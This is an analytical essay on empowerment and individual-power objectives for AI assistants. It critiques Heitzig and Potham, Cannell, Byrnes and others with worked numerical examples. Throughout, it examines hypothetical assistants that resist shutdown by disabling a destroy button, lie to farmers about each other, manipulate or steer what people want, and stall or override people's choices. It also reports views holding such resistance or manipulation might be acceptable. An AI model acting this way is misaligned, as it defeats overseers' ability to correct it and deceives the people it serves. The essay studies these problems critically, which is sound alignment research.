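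The result in the case of the hospital and the three storerooms also depends on the list of goals. Individual power weights all goals equally, so clearing the storeroom doors still scores 2 bits and clearing the hospital door 1 bit, even if nine people in ten want the hospital. A designer could reverse this ranking by replacing "reach the hospital" with four goals, such as seeing a doctor, having an X-ray, collecting a prescription and visiting a patient. With the same hallway and the same people, clearing the hospital door would then score log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits.

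*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges this problem and suggests making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a separate list. This would reduce the designer's discretion but bring the switches back. The paper also suggests weighting the goals by how likely a person is to have them and updating the weights as the assistant learns. The weights would solve the hospital case, as they do in Kreps's formula, but the assistant would again be inferring goals, to a degree the designer could set by choosing how fast it learns and forgets.

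An assistant with any influence over the list of goals would also have an incentive to game it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximizing this kind of objective can do so, and they say that a companion manuscript studies the problem and a possible repair. They do not claim that individual power is a safe objective on its own. But their theorems show that a person with enough individual power over mutually exclusive goals must have at least a certain level of empowerment, while high empowerment does not guarantee that she can reach any of her goals.

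### The evidence so far

Most of Heitzig and Potham's results are proofs about small invented situations, and their only experiment, in the 2025 paper, was also small. A simulated person was behind a locked door in a grid, and every open square was a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. This shows that an assistant can learn from the measure without knowing the person's goal. But empowerment also rises when a door opens, and Heitzig and Potham didn't compare the two, so the experiment doesn't show that their measure is better.

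Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the two kinds of measure in 1,000 random environments, ranking the 50 states in each by empowerment and by a quantity that increases with individual power. Agreement between the rankings averaged 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. These environments had no irrelevant switches or miswired controls, and the simulated person always chose the best action for her goal, so the measures might differ more in realistic settings. The comparison doesn't show which ranking real people would prefer.

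Heitzig and Potham also expect less welcome behaviour. The assistant might mislead people about one another if false beliefs made them more capable, withhold things they could use to harm themselves, and prevent anyone from destroying it. They call for independent red-teaming, in which outsiders look for ways the approach could go wrong. They leave large-scale estimation and empirical tests to a companion paper.

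They want outsiders to examine the danger of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but wrong model of people. Suppose a person has six options and the assistant's estimate of her β rises from 1 to 3. Her calculated power rises from −0.43 to 1.94 bits, although she has the same options and is no better at choosing among them.

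## When a person wants to use up or give up options

Suppose a person has a one-way ticket to any one of eight destinations. She can use it on any day, but she can't leave once she arrives. Before she travels, she has 3 bits of empowerment, or 3.17 if staying home counts as a ninth option. After she travels, she has 0, even if she is where she wanted to be.

An assistant that adds up her empowerment day by day therefore scores higher the longer she waits. Over 30 days, it scores 6 bits if she leaves after two days, 30 bits if she leaves after ten and 90 bits if she never leaves but could still go to any of the destinations. The score doesn't depend on which destination she chooses.

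How the assistant would keep her at home depends on whether the calculation includes the assistant's own interference. If it doesn't, the assistant can refuse to drive her to the station, and the score will still count eight places she can't reach. If the calculation does include it, a permanent refusal scores 0, and the assistant scores higher by delaying her or by making her want to stay.

Discounting later days can shrink the assistant's incentive to keep her from leaving, but doesn't remove it. If each day counts for 99% of the day before, leaving after ten days scores 28.7 bits and never leaving scores 300. If each day counts for half of the day before, the scores are 5.99 and 6, a difference so small that almost any other consideration could outweigh it.

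If the assistant counts her empowerment only up to a fixed date, it has a reason to keep her at home until then. With a rolling 30-day window, the cut-off moves forward every day and that reason never goes away. The designer could avoid both problems by scoring her options only at the moment she decides. The assistant would then protect her choice and be indifferent to how she used it, but also to whatever happened to her afterwards.

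### Landing

Stephen Zhao considered doing research on human empowerment but decided against it, partly because of this problem. In a comment on Cannell's essay, he wrote that people sometimes want to commit to a decision and accept what follows, even if it leaves them with less power. His examples were tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who let others tie them to a tree. He also pointed to Du and colleagues' lunar-landing copilot, which overrode the pilot and hovered when the bonus for empowerment was too large.

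Du and colleagues concluded from this that an assistant that mostly maximizes empowerment can prevent landing altogether. This is probably because the copilot received the bonus at every step in the air but the landing reward only once. The bonus was also calculated from simulated random moves, without accounting for the copilot's interference, so a hovering lander could score well even while the copilot was overriding the pilot.

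Cannell replied that the game is too short to show what a copilot maximizing long-term empowerment would do. In a real mission, the lander would run out of fuel and crash, and a crew that landed safely might have years of work ahead. He also thought the hovering showed only that the designer had chosen a bad setting, since the copilot helped at other settings. Zhao answered that an objective that works only in small amounts isn't safe to maximize.

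Cannell is right that a fuel limit gives the assistant a reason to land, but the limit doesn't give it a reason to land when the pilot wants to. Suppose she has 3 bits of empowerment in the air and 1 bit on the ground, and the fuel lasts ten minutes. Summed minute by minute over an hour, landing immediately scores 60 bits, landing after nine minutes scores 78, and hovering until the fuel runs out scores 30. The assistant would therefore keep her in the air for as long as it safely could.

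### Spending, marrying and taking vows

Cannell conceded that a machine that maximized only empowerment would never let someone spend $100 on a good meal if saving the money gave her more power later. He wrote that empowerment stands in only for the long-term part of what people want. He expected that learning the short-term part would be much easier than modelling everything a person values.

He also argued that people who seem to give up power are often exchanging one kind for another. Money spent on an evening with friends buys social influence, and the submarine trip buys knowledge and a good story. He accepted that someone who eats an expensive meal alone does sacrifice power for pleasure.

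Suppose the number of things a person could do is proportional to her savings. Spending $100 on the meal then lowers her empowerment by about 0.01 bits if she has $10,000, and by 1 bit if she has $200. The assistant would therefore object far more to a poor person's treat than to a rich person's. Its objection might help the poor person budget sensibly, or it might deprive her of her only pleasure that month, but the score is the same in both cases.

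The division between short-term and long-term aims doesn't help with marriage or a religious vow, because these are long-term aims that involve giving up options. A defender could say that commitments also create options. Two people who trust each other to stay can buy a house or raise a child together, and someone who couldn't make a binding promise would find it hard to borrow money. Empowerment does count both the ability to commit and any new options that follow. But if a vow removes more options than it adds, the assistant has a reason to preserve a person's ability to take it and also a reason to prevent them from taking it.

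An assistant that aims to empower people would also favour a vow with an easy way out, which some people would be grateful for. But a nun who wants to give her whole life to her order might not find a vow worth taking if she could drop it at any time.

### Refusing treatment and ending one's life

Suppose a person with a terminal illness refuses a treatment that would give her twelve months in hospital, with 2 bits of empowerment each month, and chooses six months at home with 5 bits each month. The total is 30 bits at home and 24 in hospital, so the assistant would support her refusal. If she had 3 bits a month in hospital, that total would be 36 and the assistant would oppose her. In both cases the assistant would give no weight to her refusal or to her reasons for it, such as a religious objection to the treatment or a wish to die at home.

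Death reduces a person's empowerment to 0, so an assistant that maximizes her empowerment will nearly always try to keep her alive. Cannell accepted this and considered it an advantage of the proposal. He imagined Bob, a happy man who develops a tumour that makes him suicidal. Cannell argued that Bob, before he fell ill, would have wanted to be protected from this, and that most suicidal people would choose to be free of their suffering without dying if they could.

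This is a good argument for treating Bob, but it depends on what Bob valued before his illness, which his empowerment score leaves out. The assistant would have the same reason to stop someone from choosing an assisted death even if she was close to death from a painful disease, had considered the decision for a year and lived in a country where it was legal. Another commenter told Cannell that the design has failed if a person has to overpower the machine or bargain with it to get something they might validly want. Cannell replied that the person wouldn't have to bargain, because the machine would already be trying to give them more power. His reply works unless the person wants less power.

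The distinction between soft and hard paternalism separates Bob from the dying patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* explains it with John Stuart Mill's example of a person about to walk across a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would hold him back if there were no other way to find out whether he knew about the damage, but would let him cross if he knew and still wanted to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the soft view. He held that when someone isn't acting fully voluntarily, others may step in to inform him or point out flaws in his reasoning, but must respect the voluntary choice he then makes.

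John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives a similar rule, that an adult who is able to think about a risk should be warned of it and then left free to take it.

An assistant that maximizes empowerment behaves like a hard paternalist. It might tell the walker about the bridge, because knowing which paths are safe gives him more control. But if he still wants to cross, the expected loss of his future options hasn't changed, so the assistant has the same reason to stop him. Heitzig and Potham's assistant comes closer to the soft view because it asks people to confirm their orders, although this catches slips without showing whether people know the risks.

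### Fences and self-binding

Some restrictions seem to serve the people they restrict. In the same discussion, a commenter listed fences at the top of stairs, limits on the sale of dangerous drugs, and electrical sockets that hide the live wires. Cannell replied that these are empowering overall, because they take away far fewer options than injury, addiction and death do.

Whether he is right depends on how the assistant predicts behaviour. Suppose a child upstairs can reach four rooms, plus a fifth place if she can jump down the stairs. A fence leaves her with 2 bits a day, and an open staircase gives her 2.32. Over ten days, the fence scores 20 bits and the open staircase scores 23.2 if she never falls. With a 10% chance each day of a fall that ends her options, the open staircase scores only 15.1. The fence becomes the better choice once the risk reaches about 3% a day.

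Channel capacity assumes that a person makes the best possible use of her actions, which would never include choosing to fall down a staircase. A fence at the top of the stairs could therefore never raise her empowerment just by removing choices. It could do so by preventing accidental slips, but counting protection from her own bad choices as a benefit would require a forecast of what she will actually do.

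The commenter concluded that the assistant would need a model of human irrationality, and that building one is most of the difficulty of aligning AI with human values. Cannell disagreed. He wrote that the assistant should use its own, better model of the world and put up the fence even if the child doesn't understand why.

An assistant that aims to preserve people's options has to predict that a child will fall, but it doesn't have to decide whether falling would be irrational. Likewise, if it predicts that taking a drug will leave a person with fewer options, it has a reason to keep the drug from her, whether she is about to make a mistake or has weighed the risks and still wants it. The assistant is easier to build because it doesn't have to judge her reasoning, but this also makes it a hard paternalist, since it has a reason to interfere even with informed choices.

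Restraining someone seems different when the person has asked for it. In *Paternalism* (1971), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin uses the story of Odysseus, who knew the Sirens' song would enchant him, so he ordered his men to tie him to the mast and ignore any later orders to release him. Dworkin thinks the men may keep him tied even if he claims to have changed his mind, since that is what he wanted to guard against. An assistant that maximized empowerment would also tie him up, because he would otherwise sail to his death, but it would do so whether or not he had asked. It would also have a reason to untie Zhao's protesters from their tree, even though they had asked to be tied there.

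### A goal she never reaches

Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power by counting the goals she can reach, which seems to address this problem. *A Fair Objective* argues that their assistant will eventually obey her order, because if it never did, she couldn't reach her goal and would have no power over it. This rules out a permanent refusal, but any empowerment calculation that included the assistant's interference would also do that.

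A long delay is different. Suppose the person with the ticket asks once a day to leave, and the assistant agrees each time with a fixed probability. Suppose also that the eight destinations are her only goals, and that the discount factor is 0.99 per day.

| Chance that the assistant agrees each day | Average wait | Her power on each day at home | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 day | 2.97 bits | 3 bits |
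| 10% | 10 days | 2.72 bits | 27 bits |
| 1% | 100 days | 0.99 bits | 99 bits |

Delay lowers her power each day, but it adds days on which she has some. Heitzig and Potham's formula for long-term power gives more weight than a plain sum would to periods when people have little power. It still ranks these three policies in the same order if the assistant's own discount is 0.99 and the parameters for aversion to inequality and risk are all 1.

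The confirmation result in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* avoids this problem by assuming that the assistant has already committed to obeying and has an objective that covers only her present power. The paper also mentions using long-term power as a limit on some other objective, for example by forbidding any action that lowers that power. Such a ban would be worse for her, since the assistant could never help her leave.

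### Withholding dangerous things

Heitzig and Potham hypothesize that their assistant would give someone the means to harm herself only if it believes she most probably won't, but they haven't proved or tested this. Having the means increases her power now, while harming herself would reduce it later, so the assistant weighs the two. An assistant that considered only her present power would give her the means regardless of what she might do with them.

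Parents and pharmacists do something similar, but the assistant's decision depends on a forecast about one person. If two people ask for the same sharp knife, the assistant might refuse the one with a history of depression, even though that person wants it for cooking. For poisons, *On Liberty* recommends the less restrictive measure of labelling the bottle, since no buyer could want to be unaware of the danger. Mill thought that always requiring a doctor's certificate would make a poison expensive, and sometimes impossible, to obtain for legitimate uses.

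### Pausing and destroying the assistant

A person may also want to give up the assistant itself. Heitzig and Potham consider an assistant that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each working button adds 1 bit to the person's power. When the assistant stops running, she loses its help and her power falls. The assistant assigns a probability to each press without considering why she might press the button.

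They conclude that the assistant will usually leave its pause button working and disable its destroy button, because destruction, unlike a pause, is permanent. In their numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power with the assistant's help and 90 bits without it. The assistant allows pausing if the chance that she pauses it at any step is below about one in eleven. A plain average gives roughly the same threshold. Having the button always adds 1 bit, and she loses 10 bits while the assistant is paused, so the button raises her average power if the assistant is paused less than a tenth of the time.

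However, the calculation contains a mistake. The paper's definition of long-term power uses a person's power in bits as an exponent of 2, but the proof raises the number of bits itself to a power. This greatly understates how much weight the objective puts on periods of low power. Under the stated definition, with the aversion parameters at 1, the assistant in this example would allow pausing only if the chance was below about one in a thousand, and it would tolerate the destroy button even less.

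The more she depends on the assistant, the less likely it is to let her switch it off. If its help were worth only 2 bits to her, it would leave the pause button working as long as the chance of a pause was below about one in three. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the assistant assume a small risk that it will start acting at random, or even against people's power, which would give it a reason to reduce people's dependence on it. They are not sure that resisting shutdown is a fault, because the assistant would do so only when this increased human power as they measure it.

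The buttons raise her power most when she is unlikely to press them, just as the ticket does when she is unlikely to travel. But people usually want an off switch for when they disagree with the machine, including about whether they are better off leaving it on.

### Selling oneself into slavery

Mill opposed almost all interference with adults for their own good, yet he thought the law should not uphold a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an argument for restricting a person's autonomy in the short run to protect it in the long run. It adds that if autonomy is something to maximize, this kind of argument can amount to counting autonomy among an action's good consequences.

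An assistant that maximizes empowerment applies the argument to everything. The slavery contract and the one-way trip both take a person from 3 bits to 0, so the assistant has the same reason to prevent each. Most people would see a large difference between them. The slave gives control of his later decisions to a master, who may use it against him, whereas nobody else gains control over the traveller. If the law refuses to enforce the contract, the man can still work for the same master for as long as he likes, but the law won't make him stay.

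Dworkin's essay contains an argument even closer to the case for empowerment. He suggests that rational people would agree in advance to some paternalism, partly because anyone would want certain goods, such as health, to pursue her own good, however she conceives of it. People use this argument to justify compulsory education for children, and he thinks it extends further. Cannell's case for empowerment starts from the same kind of goods, but Dworkin uses them to explain when others may overrule her. Dworkin adds that such an agreement would need carefully defined limits because it would be something like a blank check, and a score to be maximized contains no such limits.

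### The case for not asking about values

Defenders of empowerment can reply that an assistant that acts on a person's values can also be paternalistic, because it has to interpret those values. It can follow what she says, what her behaviour suggests, what she would want if she knew more, or what would be good for her. Each option after the first gives it more room to substitute its judgment for hers. If it concludes that she doesn't really want cake, for example, it may put the cake out of reach in order to serve her.

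An assistant that never asks about a person's values can't come to favour the life its designers would have chosen for her. Its only judgment about what is good for her is that she should have options, and it applies that judgment to everyone. It has no view on what she should eat or believe. Its errors may also be easier to correct. An assistant that infers goals may take her to the seaside because it wrongly concludes that she wants to go there, whereas one that keeps all eight destinations open still lets her go somewhere else.

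This argument is strong when she loses little by keeping her options open, as in the hallway with several doors, but weaker once she has decided. Because the assistant doesn't know her values, it can't impose a destination on her, but it also can't treat her decision as a reason to help her go. An assistant that inferred goals well would take her to the station, so it would be less paternalistic about whether she goes at all, though more paternalistic about where she goes.

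It might be possible to keep most of the advantage. Zhao suggested an assistant that switches from empowering a person to helping with her goal when it detects that she intends to commit, though he expected this to be difficult. Detecting that intention is at least a narrower task than working out what she values. The assistant would need to know only whether she has made up her mind, and it could ask her. It wouldn't need to know why she prefers the seaside or whether she will be happy there. A soft paternalist would also have it check that she is sober and knows the ticket is one-way.

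## Influence on what the person chooses

An assistant can change what a person does without adding or removing options, by persuading her to choose one of them. Suppose she chooses between A and B, reliably gets whichever she picks, and has the same options afterwards either way. The measure the assistant maximizes determines how much, if at all, influencing her choice lowers its score.

Her empowerment is 1 bit because she could pick either option. It stays at 1 bit even if the assistant persuades her to pick A every time.

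A person's effective empowerment depends on how she actually chooses. If she is choosing between two options, A and B, it is 1 bit if she picks at random, about 0.47 bits if she picks A nine times in ten, and 0 if she always picks A. An assistant that maximized effective empowerment would score lower if it fixed her choice, but higher if it made a decided person waver. The gain is largest for people who are already certain. Lowering someone's chance of picking A from 100% to 90% adds 0.47 bits, while lowering it from 60% to 50% adds only 0.03.

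The assistant could also supply the randomness itself by tossing a coin each morning and talking her into whichever option comes up. Her choices look random to anyone who doesn't know about the coin, so her effective empowerment is 1 bit even though the assistant decides every time. The score drops to 0 if the calculation accounts for what the assistant said to her beforehand, so a designer who uses this measure has to include the conversation in the state.

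Individual power, Heitzig and Potham's measure, adds up a person's capability for every goal she might have. She would get A if she wanted A and B if she wanted B, so her power is 1 bit, and changing which one she actually wants doesn't affect it. The calculation also holds each goal fixed, so it can't represent an assistant that talks her out of a goal while she is pursuing it. Some lies do lower her power. If the assistant tells her that B is shut, she would no longer try for B even if she wanted it, and her power falls to 0.

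| The person | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks A or B at random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Picks A nine times in ten | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Always picks A because the assistant made her want it | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Always picks A because she believes the lie that B is shut | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Individual power therefore gives her some protection against lies about how to get what she wants, but none against changes to what she wants.

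### When something else pays for persuasion

An assistant whose only objective was her empowerment would have no reason to steer her in this example, which is an advantage over a salesman. But that objective also gives it no reason to avoid steering her, and most practical assistants have a second aim that could favor steering. Du and colleagues, for instance, added empowerment to an ordinary reward.

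Suppose a person is choosing between options A and B, and an assistant earns 1 point if she picks A, perhaps because A is quicker to carry out, and 10 points for each bit of her empowerment. If she picks A half the time, the assistant's expected score is 10.5. Refusing to provide B would lower the score to 1, because she would lose her only bit. Talking her into A would raise it to 11, because B would still be available to her. A designer might respond by increasing the weight on empowerment to a million, but this would only increase the penalty for blocking B, and persuasion would still carry no penalty.

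Using effective empowerment instead does discourage persuasion. With the same weight of 10, making her always pick A would cut the score to 1, but a small push toward A would still raise the score. If the weight is c units per bit, the assistant scores highest when the odds that she picks A are 2^(1/c) to 1, which gives a 52% chance of A at a weight of 10 and a 67% chance at a weight of 1. If she already picked A nine times in ten, an assistant with a weight of 1 would try to talk her out of it about a quarter of the time, even though it gets a higher reward when she picks A.

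The assistant is no longer indifferent if A and B leave her with different options. If A leaves her with more, an assistant that looks far enough ahead has a reason to talk her into it. Cannell accepted this in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He asked whether a machine built to empower people would try to make them less interested in socializing, sex, video games and other things that take up their time, and answered "Yes and no." He expected such a machine to focus first on improving itself, though he thought "clever words" that nudged people towards more power would be an easy gain. Later, human minds might become the main limit on human empowerment, and the machine would then try to change them. He thought such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest, because power helps with nearly any goal.

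Byrnes objected that he didn't see how the formula would distinguish between two cases. In the first, which he called good, an AI spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to a person on Tuesday. In the second, which he called bad, the AI spends Monday brainwashing her to be hungrier for power, so that from Tuesday on she gathers more resources herself. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than any human would do better by generating the wealth for her directly.

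His reply shows that the first plan may work better, but the machine could carry out both. Suppose it has made her rich and she plans to give away half of her money. If the number of things she could do is proportional to her wealth, talking her out of the gift adds 1 bit to her empowerment, however rich she is. Doubling her fortune again would also add 1 bit, but a conversation may be much easier.

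### Making her easier to satisfy

Ignoring a person's goals does remove one motive for manipulating her. An assistant rewarded for satisfying her can get more reward by making her easier to satisfy.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) models this problem formally. It extends the usual framework of states, actions and rewards by letting the person's reward function change over time and letting the assistant influence it. The same event can then score differently under her earlier and later values.

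Suppose a person can read or play a game each evening. Reading is worth 8 to her and the game is worth 2. With some effort, the assistant could get her hooked on the game, after which the game would be worth 10 and reading 1. An assistant that scored each evening by the values she had that evening would eventually gain by hooking her. An assistant that always used her original values wouldn't, because hooking her would replace evenings worth 8 with evenings worth 2. But it would also keep giving her books if she came to prefer painting after years of reflection.

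Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what an aligned assistant should aim for when values can change. They found each can either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. They also showed that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence in such settings.

Empowerment does not reward this kind of influence. If the person can read or play a game every evening, she has 1 bit of empowerment whether or not the assistant has hooked her on the game. The incentive to influence her returns if a designer weights her goals by how likely she is to have them, which is the change that would make Heitzig and Potham's assistant clear the way to the hospital. Suppose she can always achieve goal A, can achieve goal B half the time, and is equally likely to want either. With their suggested exponent of 2, her weighted power is log₂(0.5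 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25), or −0.68 bits. Persuading her to want only A raises it to 0. Making B always achievable would do the same, but it might take more effort.

The philosopher Jon Elster discussed a similar adjustment through the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox adjusts his own preferences, but an assistant with weighted goals could adjust the person's, and its records would show that she was getting what she wanted more often.

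### False beliefs about other people

Heitzig and Potham's assistant would sometimes have an incentive to mislead people about one another. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, they expect this when people who respond sensibly to one another usually end up with a bad result, and the results that would give them the most power are far from any they would settle on themselves.

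For example, suppose two farmers share a canal. If both clear their halves, each can grow any one of four crops, which gives each 2 bits of power. If either doesn't, each can grow only one crop and has 0 bits. Each would clear her half if she expected the other to, but neither expects it. The assistant could falsely tell each farmer that the other has decided to clear her half. Both would then do so, and each would gain 2 bits.

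Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for the gap between what people believe about one another and what the assistant's own model predicts they will do. This should discourage the assistant from falsely telling a farmer that her neighbour will take revenge if she doesn't dig. It may not discourage the original lie, because once both farmers believe it, both dig, and their beliefs match the assistant's prediction. The penalty also covers only beliefs about other people's behaviour, so it wouldn't apply if the assistant told both farmers that a drought was coming.

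They aren't sure this is a fault, just as they aren't sure about resisting shutdown. A farmer who found out about the deception might disagree, especially since the assistant could have asked each farmer whether she would dig if the other promised to. That would have got the canal cleared without deceiving anyone.

### What makes influence manipulative

One definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgment. This covers a catchy tune that makes her reach for A without thinking, but it leaves out many lies, because someone who falsely believes that B is shut may still reason well from that belief. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which covers both the tune and the lie but not a friend who openly plays on her guilt.

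Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that is faulty by the manipulator's own standards. Exaggerating the dangers of an option to frighten someone would count. Warning them about a danger the speaker sincerely believes in would not, even if the speaker turned out to be wrong. It is harder to explain on this account why nagging a friend until she gives in would be manipulative, since she may make no mistake. Some philosophers therefore also count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation.

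Other accounts look at how the influencer chooses a method. Moti Gorin argued that people can manipulate others by giving them good reasons. Michael Klenk's view helps to explain how, because he thinks manipulators are careless about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. On this view, a salesman manipulates a customer if he lists the real advantages of A but would have been just as happy to persuade her with a tune.

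An assistant that maximizes empowerment closely fits Klenk's description. If choosing A would leave the person with more options, the assistant values a fair comparison, a tune and a lie equally, as long as each gets her to choose A. It has a reason to prefer the fair comparison only if that works better, or if what she learns from it will make her more capable later.

### Whether counsel can be told apart from manipulation

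A designer could try to add a rule against manipulation. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that nobody knows how to write such a rule precisely, and that a precise rule may be impossible. People's goals are partly unsettled and open to influence, and he sees no principled line between changing them in a good way (counsel) and in a bad way (manipulation).

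According to Byrnes, people distinguish influence from manipulation using an intuitive picture of free will, in which each person's choices start from a will that nothing else causes. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, we trace the result back to Bob's will and say that he manipulated her. Byrnes thinks this picture is incoherent, because every choice has earlier causes, including hunger, upbringing and conversation. He also thinks that whether we call something influence or manipulation depends partly on whether we like the result.

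He worries that the better a machine could predict people's choices, the less it could rely on a concept that treats those choices as having no causes. If it were pursuing some outcome under a rule against manipulating people, it could gradually shift their norms towards that outcome while classifying everything it said as helpful advice.

Some readers replied that manipulation can be defined without assuming that people have an uncaused will. One described deception as giving someone false or partial information that predictably leads her to act on mistaken beliefs, in a way that serves the deceiver's aims. Byrnes answered that he had discussed free will mainly to show that manipulation might have no precise definition, and that his main evidence was that the definitions people had proposed had failed.

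The readers seem to be right about deception. Two choices can both have causes and still differ, because evidence caused one and a lie caused the other. But this distinction doesn't help much when an honest assistant changes what someone wants. If she had no settled view about A and B before the conversation, we can't tell advice from manipulation by checking which moved her away from her goal.

Byrnes considers several proposed definitions. Under one, an agent is something whose ends are easier to predict than its means, as when we expect a grandmaster to win but can't guess the moves. This doesn't rule out brainwashing, because someone whom an AI had brainwashed into wanting paperclips could still pursue them in clever and surprising ways, and so still count as an agent. Empowerment has the same weakness, since she would still have all her options. Another proposal is to limit the assistant's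 overall impact, but Byrnes objects that true and useful facts can change someone's plans as much as a trick can.

He has more sympathy for an assistant that provides information but has no stake in what the person ends up wanting. But he also wants AI systems to explain surprising discoveries, and he doubts that anyone can explain them well without caring whether the listener understands. A reader suggested that the assistant should aim for the listener to understand the evidence and arguments, and let her draw her own conclusion.

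That seems workable for a choice like A or B, but it leaves the assistant a lot of freedom in deciding what to explain. Suppose the assistant knows three facts that favour A and three that favour B, and each would double the odds that she picks the option it favours. She starts out undecided and has time to hear three. She ends up 89% likely to pick A if all three favour A, but only 11% likely if all three favour B. In both cases everything the assistant told her was true, and she may have understood it all.

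In the same post, Byrnes suggested that Cannell expected a machine to learn how to avoid being manipulated itself and then extend that protection to people. Byrnes doubted this would work, because a machine that wants paperclips protects its goal only to get more paperclips, whereas people are still working out what they want. Cannell replied that he hadn't meant this, but he agreed that human desires are open to influence and that this complicates any approach to alignment. He also wrote that empowerment "is not the absence of being manipulated", and that manipulating people might sometimes be the best way to maximize their long-term potential. He compared this to the trade-offs parents face with their children.

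He is right that other objectives face the problem too. But an assistant that considered a person's values could give weight to her wish not to be manipulated, whereas one that maximized her empowerment would respect that wish only when doing so served her empowerment. The comparison with parents also works best for children, whose parents expect them to outgrow parental influence.

### Comparing her with the person she would have been

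Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, proposed a stopgap in 2024, which Byrnes discusses. The assistant would compare the person's values with what they would have been if the assistant had done nothing, and receive a penalty for any difference. Harms acknowledged that this would penalize advice as well as manipulation, so the assistant would have a reason to avoid even discussing the history of philosophy with the person.

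In the case of A and B, the baseline would discourage the assistant from talking her into A, with no downside. But it has an awkward consequence when other people are trying to influence her. Suppose an advertiser would have hooked her on A if the assistant had done nothing. Protecting her from the advertiser then counts as changing her values, so the assistant would be closer to the baseline if it let the advertisement through, or even if it copied the advertiser's work.

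Byrnes thought the stopgap was worse than Harms had admitted, since even plain facts change what people want. Harms replied in the comments that the penalty applies to changes in what a person values for its own sake, not to changes in their plans. Under this rule, the assistant could tell a user that a shop was closed, and the user would stop going there without any change in values. It shouldn't tell the user intense stories about the suffering of pigs that change how much the user cares about them. Byrnes then added a note that he might have overstated his objection, though he still didn't know how to train a machine to follow such a rule.

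The distinction between changing Harms's plans and changing his values is clear for the shop but not for the pigs. If he already cared about all suffering and didn't know that pigs suffer, learning this would change only his plans. If he cared about some animals and not others, learning it might change his values. An assistant would have to know which was true of him, and he might not know that himself.

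A different baseline is what she would eventually conclude on her own, with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. Counsel would move her towards that conclusion, and manipulation would move her away from it. Byrnes considers this more promising, but he asks whether the result would be well defined, whether someone who reflected for that long would stay sane, and whether we would like what she concluded. The assistant would also be back to estimating what she wants, and she couldn't easily check the estimate.

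Another proposal in the comments is that the assistant should act only if the person's possible future selves would approve on the whole, including those from futures in which it had acted differently. The writer attributed this idea, with low confidence, to the Alignment Research Center, a research organization. If the assistant got someone hooked on a game, that version of her might be glad of it, but the versions who had never been hooked could outvote her. The proposal still needs a way to decide how much each future self counts, and that decision could determine the result.

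### Clear cases and consent

Another reply is that an assistant doesn't need a perfect line between acceptable and unacceptable influence. One reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that some cases are clear, and that people can consent to having someone change them, as they do with therapists and life coaches. They can sometimes work out in advance which kinds of influence they would later be glad of, and agree to those.

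A second reader answered that some people agree to therapy or coaching and later feel manipulated. On this view, people who consent are predicting that the changes will be good, based on what they know about the helper's character and skill. They aren't approving in advance everything the helper might do.

This shows that consent isn't enough to make influence harmless, but consent is still useful. A patient who asks a therapist for help with her fear of flying has agreed to an attempt to change that fear. If the therapist also persuades her to leave her husband, we don't need a theory of manipulation to see that he has gone beyond what she agreed to. An assistant could keep to similar limits. In the A and B example, it could decline to influence the person's choice unless she asked for advice.

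A third reader suggested that the person could tell the assistant not to influence her in ways she would consider manipulative, and to report borderline cases for her to decide. A sceptical reply gave the example of an assistant that secretly likes pink ponies. It would look for ways to produce more ponies without her objecting, including ways to discourage her from asking the question that would lead her to switch it off. Someone watching from outside would see manipulation that she would never recognize.

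They disagreed mostly about what other goals the assistant has. If it mainly aims to follow her instructions, it has little reason to look for loopholes, and her rulings on borderline cases should gradually improve its judgment. If it has a strong aim of its own, it has a reason to get around her standard. An assistant that maximized empowerment would have such an aim whenever the choice affected how many options she had later.

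A list of clear cases could still rule out a lot, including lies, threats, and concealed persuasion. It would least restrict the choice of which true things to say, which is how an assistant that knows a person well has the most room to steer her.

### What existing assistants do

Evidence about influence in everyday use comes from assistants with other objectives, so it can't show how an empowerment-maximizing assistant would behave. But the simplest way to build one would be to retrain an existing model, so the evidence does show some of the behaviors a designer might start with.

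In Sharma and colleagues' study of conversations with Claude, severe risks were substantially more common when people talked about relationships and lifestyle. In one worrying pattern, the assistant wrote an entire personal message and the user appeared to send it word for word. The user's empowerment would not have changed, because she could still have written something else. Her effective empowerment might not have fallen much either, if the assistant's drafts varied and the calculation left them out.

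*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants on six kinds of behaviour, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and avoiding manipulation of the user's values. Anthropic's models gave users the most support overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation. An assistant can therefore support agency in most ways and still manipulate users' values. However, language models both simulated the users and graded the answers, so the result depends on a model's judgment of what counts as manipulation.

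Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems set to persuade were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This makes it harder to assume that persuasion would be too weak to matter under an objective that doesn't penalize it. The finding doesn't show that the systems used manipulation, since a good argument can also raise money.

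An empowerment score also captures little about how a person was influenced. For example, giving money away lowers her score by the same amount whether an AI assistant tricked her into it or she had planned the gift for years.

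## Effects on other people

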